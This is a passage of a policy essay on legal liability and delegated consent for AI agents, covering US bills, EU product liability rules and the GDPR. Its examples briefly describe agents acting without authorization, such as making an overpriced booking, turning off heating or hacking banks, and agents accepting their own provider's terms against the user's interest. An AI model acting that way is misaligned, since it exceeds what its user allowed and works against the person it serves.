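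According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Warner's draft bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization. The firm gives the example of an agent that is asked to "book a good hotel in New York" and makes a much more expensive booking than the customer expected. The bill would set up a working group on fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes by agents, but the group's stated task is to prevent harm to businesses and the government, with no mention of users. Biometric Update reports that Warner has separately urged the Treasury to write rules for agents in financial services.

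A law could protect both the hotel and the customer by letting the hotel, which relied on the booking in good faith, keep the money and requiring the agent's provider to compensate the customer. This would also give the provider a reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose a confirmation question takes ten cents' worth of everyone's time per booking and prevents a $200 mistake once in a thousand bookings. The question saves 20 cents per booking on average, so a provider that had to pay for mistakes would include it, while one that left the losses to its customers might drop it to make the product feel smoother.

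Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, announced a liability bill in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Hawley was mainly concerned with agents that hack hospitals or banks. Recklessness is a high standard, and few household mistakes would meet it. The standard should also protect most account holders, since it would be odd to call someone reckless for accepting a setup screen without reading it when nearly everyone does.

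At the same hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, under which an injured person doesn't have to prove fault. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has also floated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

Europe is further ahead. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data without proving that the company was careless. The directive could cover pipes that froze because a defective agent turned off the heating. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own, so it wouldn't have helped Robb with the low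 price or the disclosure of his address.

### Software that consents for people

An agent could answer requests from websites and devices on its user's behalf, using predictions like those Wu and colleagues tested. It could read every policy and wouldn't click "Accept" out of annoyance. People already let lawyers and relatives agree to things for them, so delegating consent isn't absurd in itself.

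The GDPR's definition of consent is an obstacle because it requires the person herself to signify agreement, and a prediction that she would agree does not meet that requirement. She also can't be informed about a request she never saw, and a general instruction to "handle my privacy" is hardly specific.

But recital 32 of the same regulation mentions "choosing technical settings" as a way to consent. If she has told her agent that a particular weather service may use her city for forecasts, and the agent passes that on, it is applying a choice she made. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, accepts in its guidance that browser settings could express consent if they cover each purpose separately and name the companies involved. Few people would write rules that detailed. So an agent could probably pass on a narrow choice lawfully, but its prediction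 about a new company or purpose would probably not count as consent.

Under American contract law, an agent that clicks "I agree" on a shop's terms may well bind its user, even though the same click wouldn't count as her consent under the GDPR.

Refusal is much easier to automate than acceptance because, under an opt-in rule, refusing leaves the user's legal position unchanged. California already lets people authorize someone else to opt out of data sales for them. A cautious agent could refuse by default, accept what its user's rules clearly allow, and ask her about the rest.

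If Amazon's assistant could accept Amazon's new data terms for a customer, Amazon would in effect be agreeing with itself. A lawyer with such a conflict would normally have to disclose it and get the client's own informed consent. Automated consent therefore needs a duty of loyalty even more than ordinary delegation does, and a law that allowed automated consent should not let agents consent to requests from their own providers.

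### The charge of paternalism

Critics can fairly object that duties that nobody can waive treat adults as unable to run their own affairs. Someone may understand exactly what an agent does with her data and still prefer a free agent to a private one that costs $20 a month.

The objection is weak for most of the duties in Warner's draft. A user could still connect whatever she liked and tell the agent to do almost anything with it. The duties mainly ensure that the agent follows her instructions with reasonable care and doesn't work against her. It is hard to think of a customer who would knowingly ask for the opposite. Consent has a similar limit in medical research, where the standard for it is strictest. American rules forbid consent forms that make volunteers give up their right to sue for negligence, however well the volunteers understand the form.

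The advertising ban stops people from trading their information for a discount, which some would knowingly do. The best defence of the ban is that a mailbox and a hallway camera also contain other people's information, which the account holder has no right to trade. That argument is persuasive for her sister's emails but much less so for her own shopping list. She loses little if contextual advertising can still pay for a free agent, but nobody knows yet whether it can.

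The ban on "any reasonably foreseeable harm" goes too far. Read literally, it could stop an agent from placing a bet or buying a risky share even when the user had asked for it, and she couldn't waive the protection. Congress could instead let a user order a particular risky act after a plain warning, since a person who says "put $50 on the grey horse" knows what she is authorizing. A general setting such as "Allow Always" would not count as such an order.
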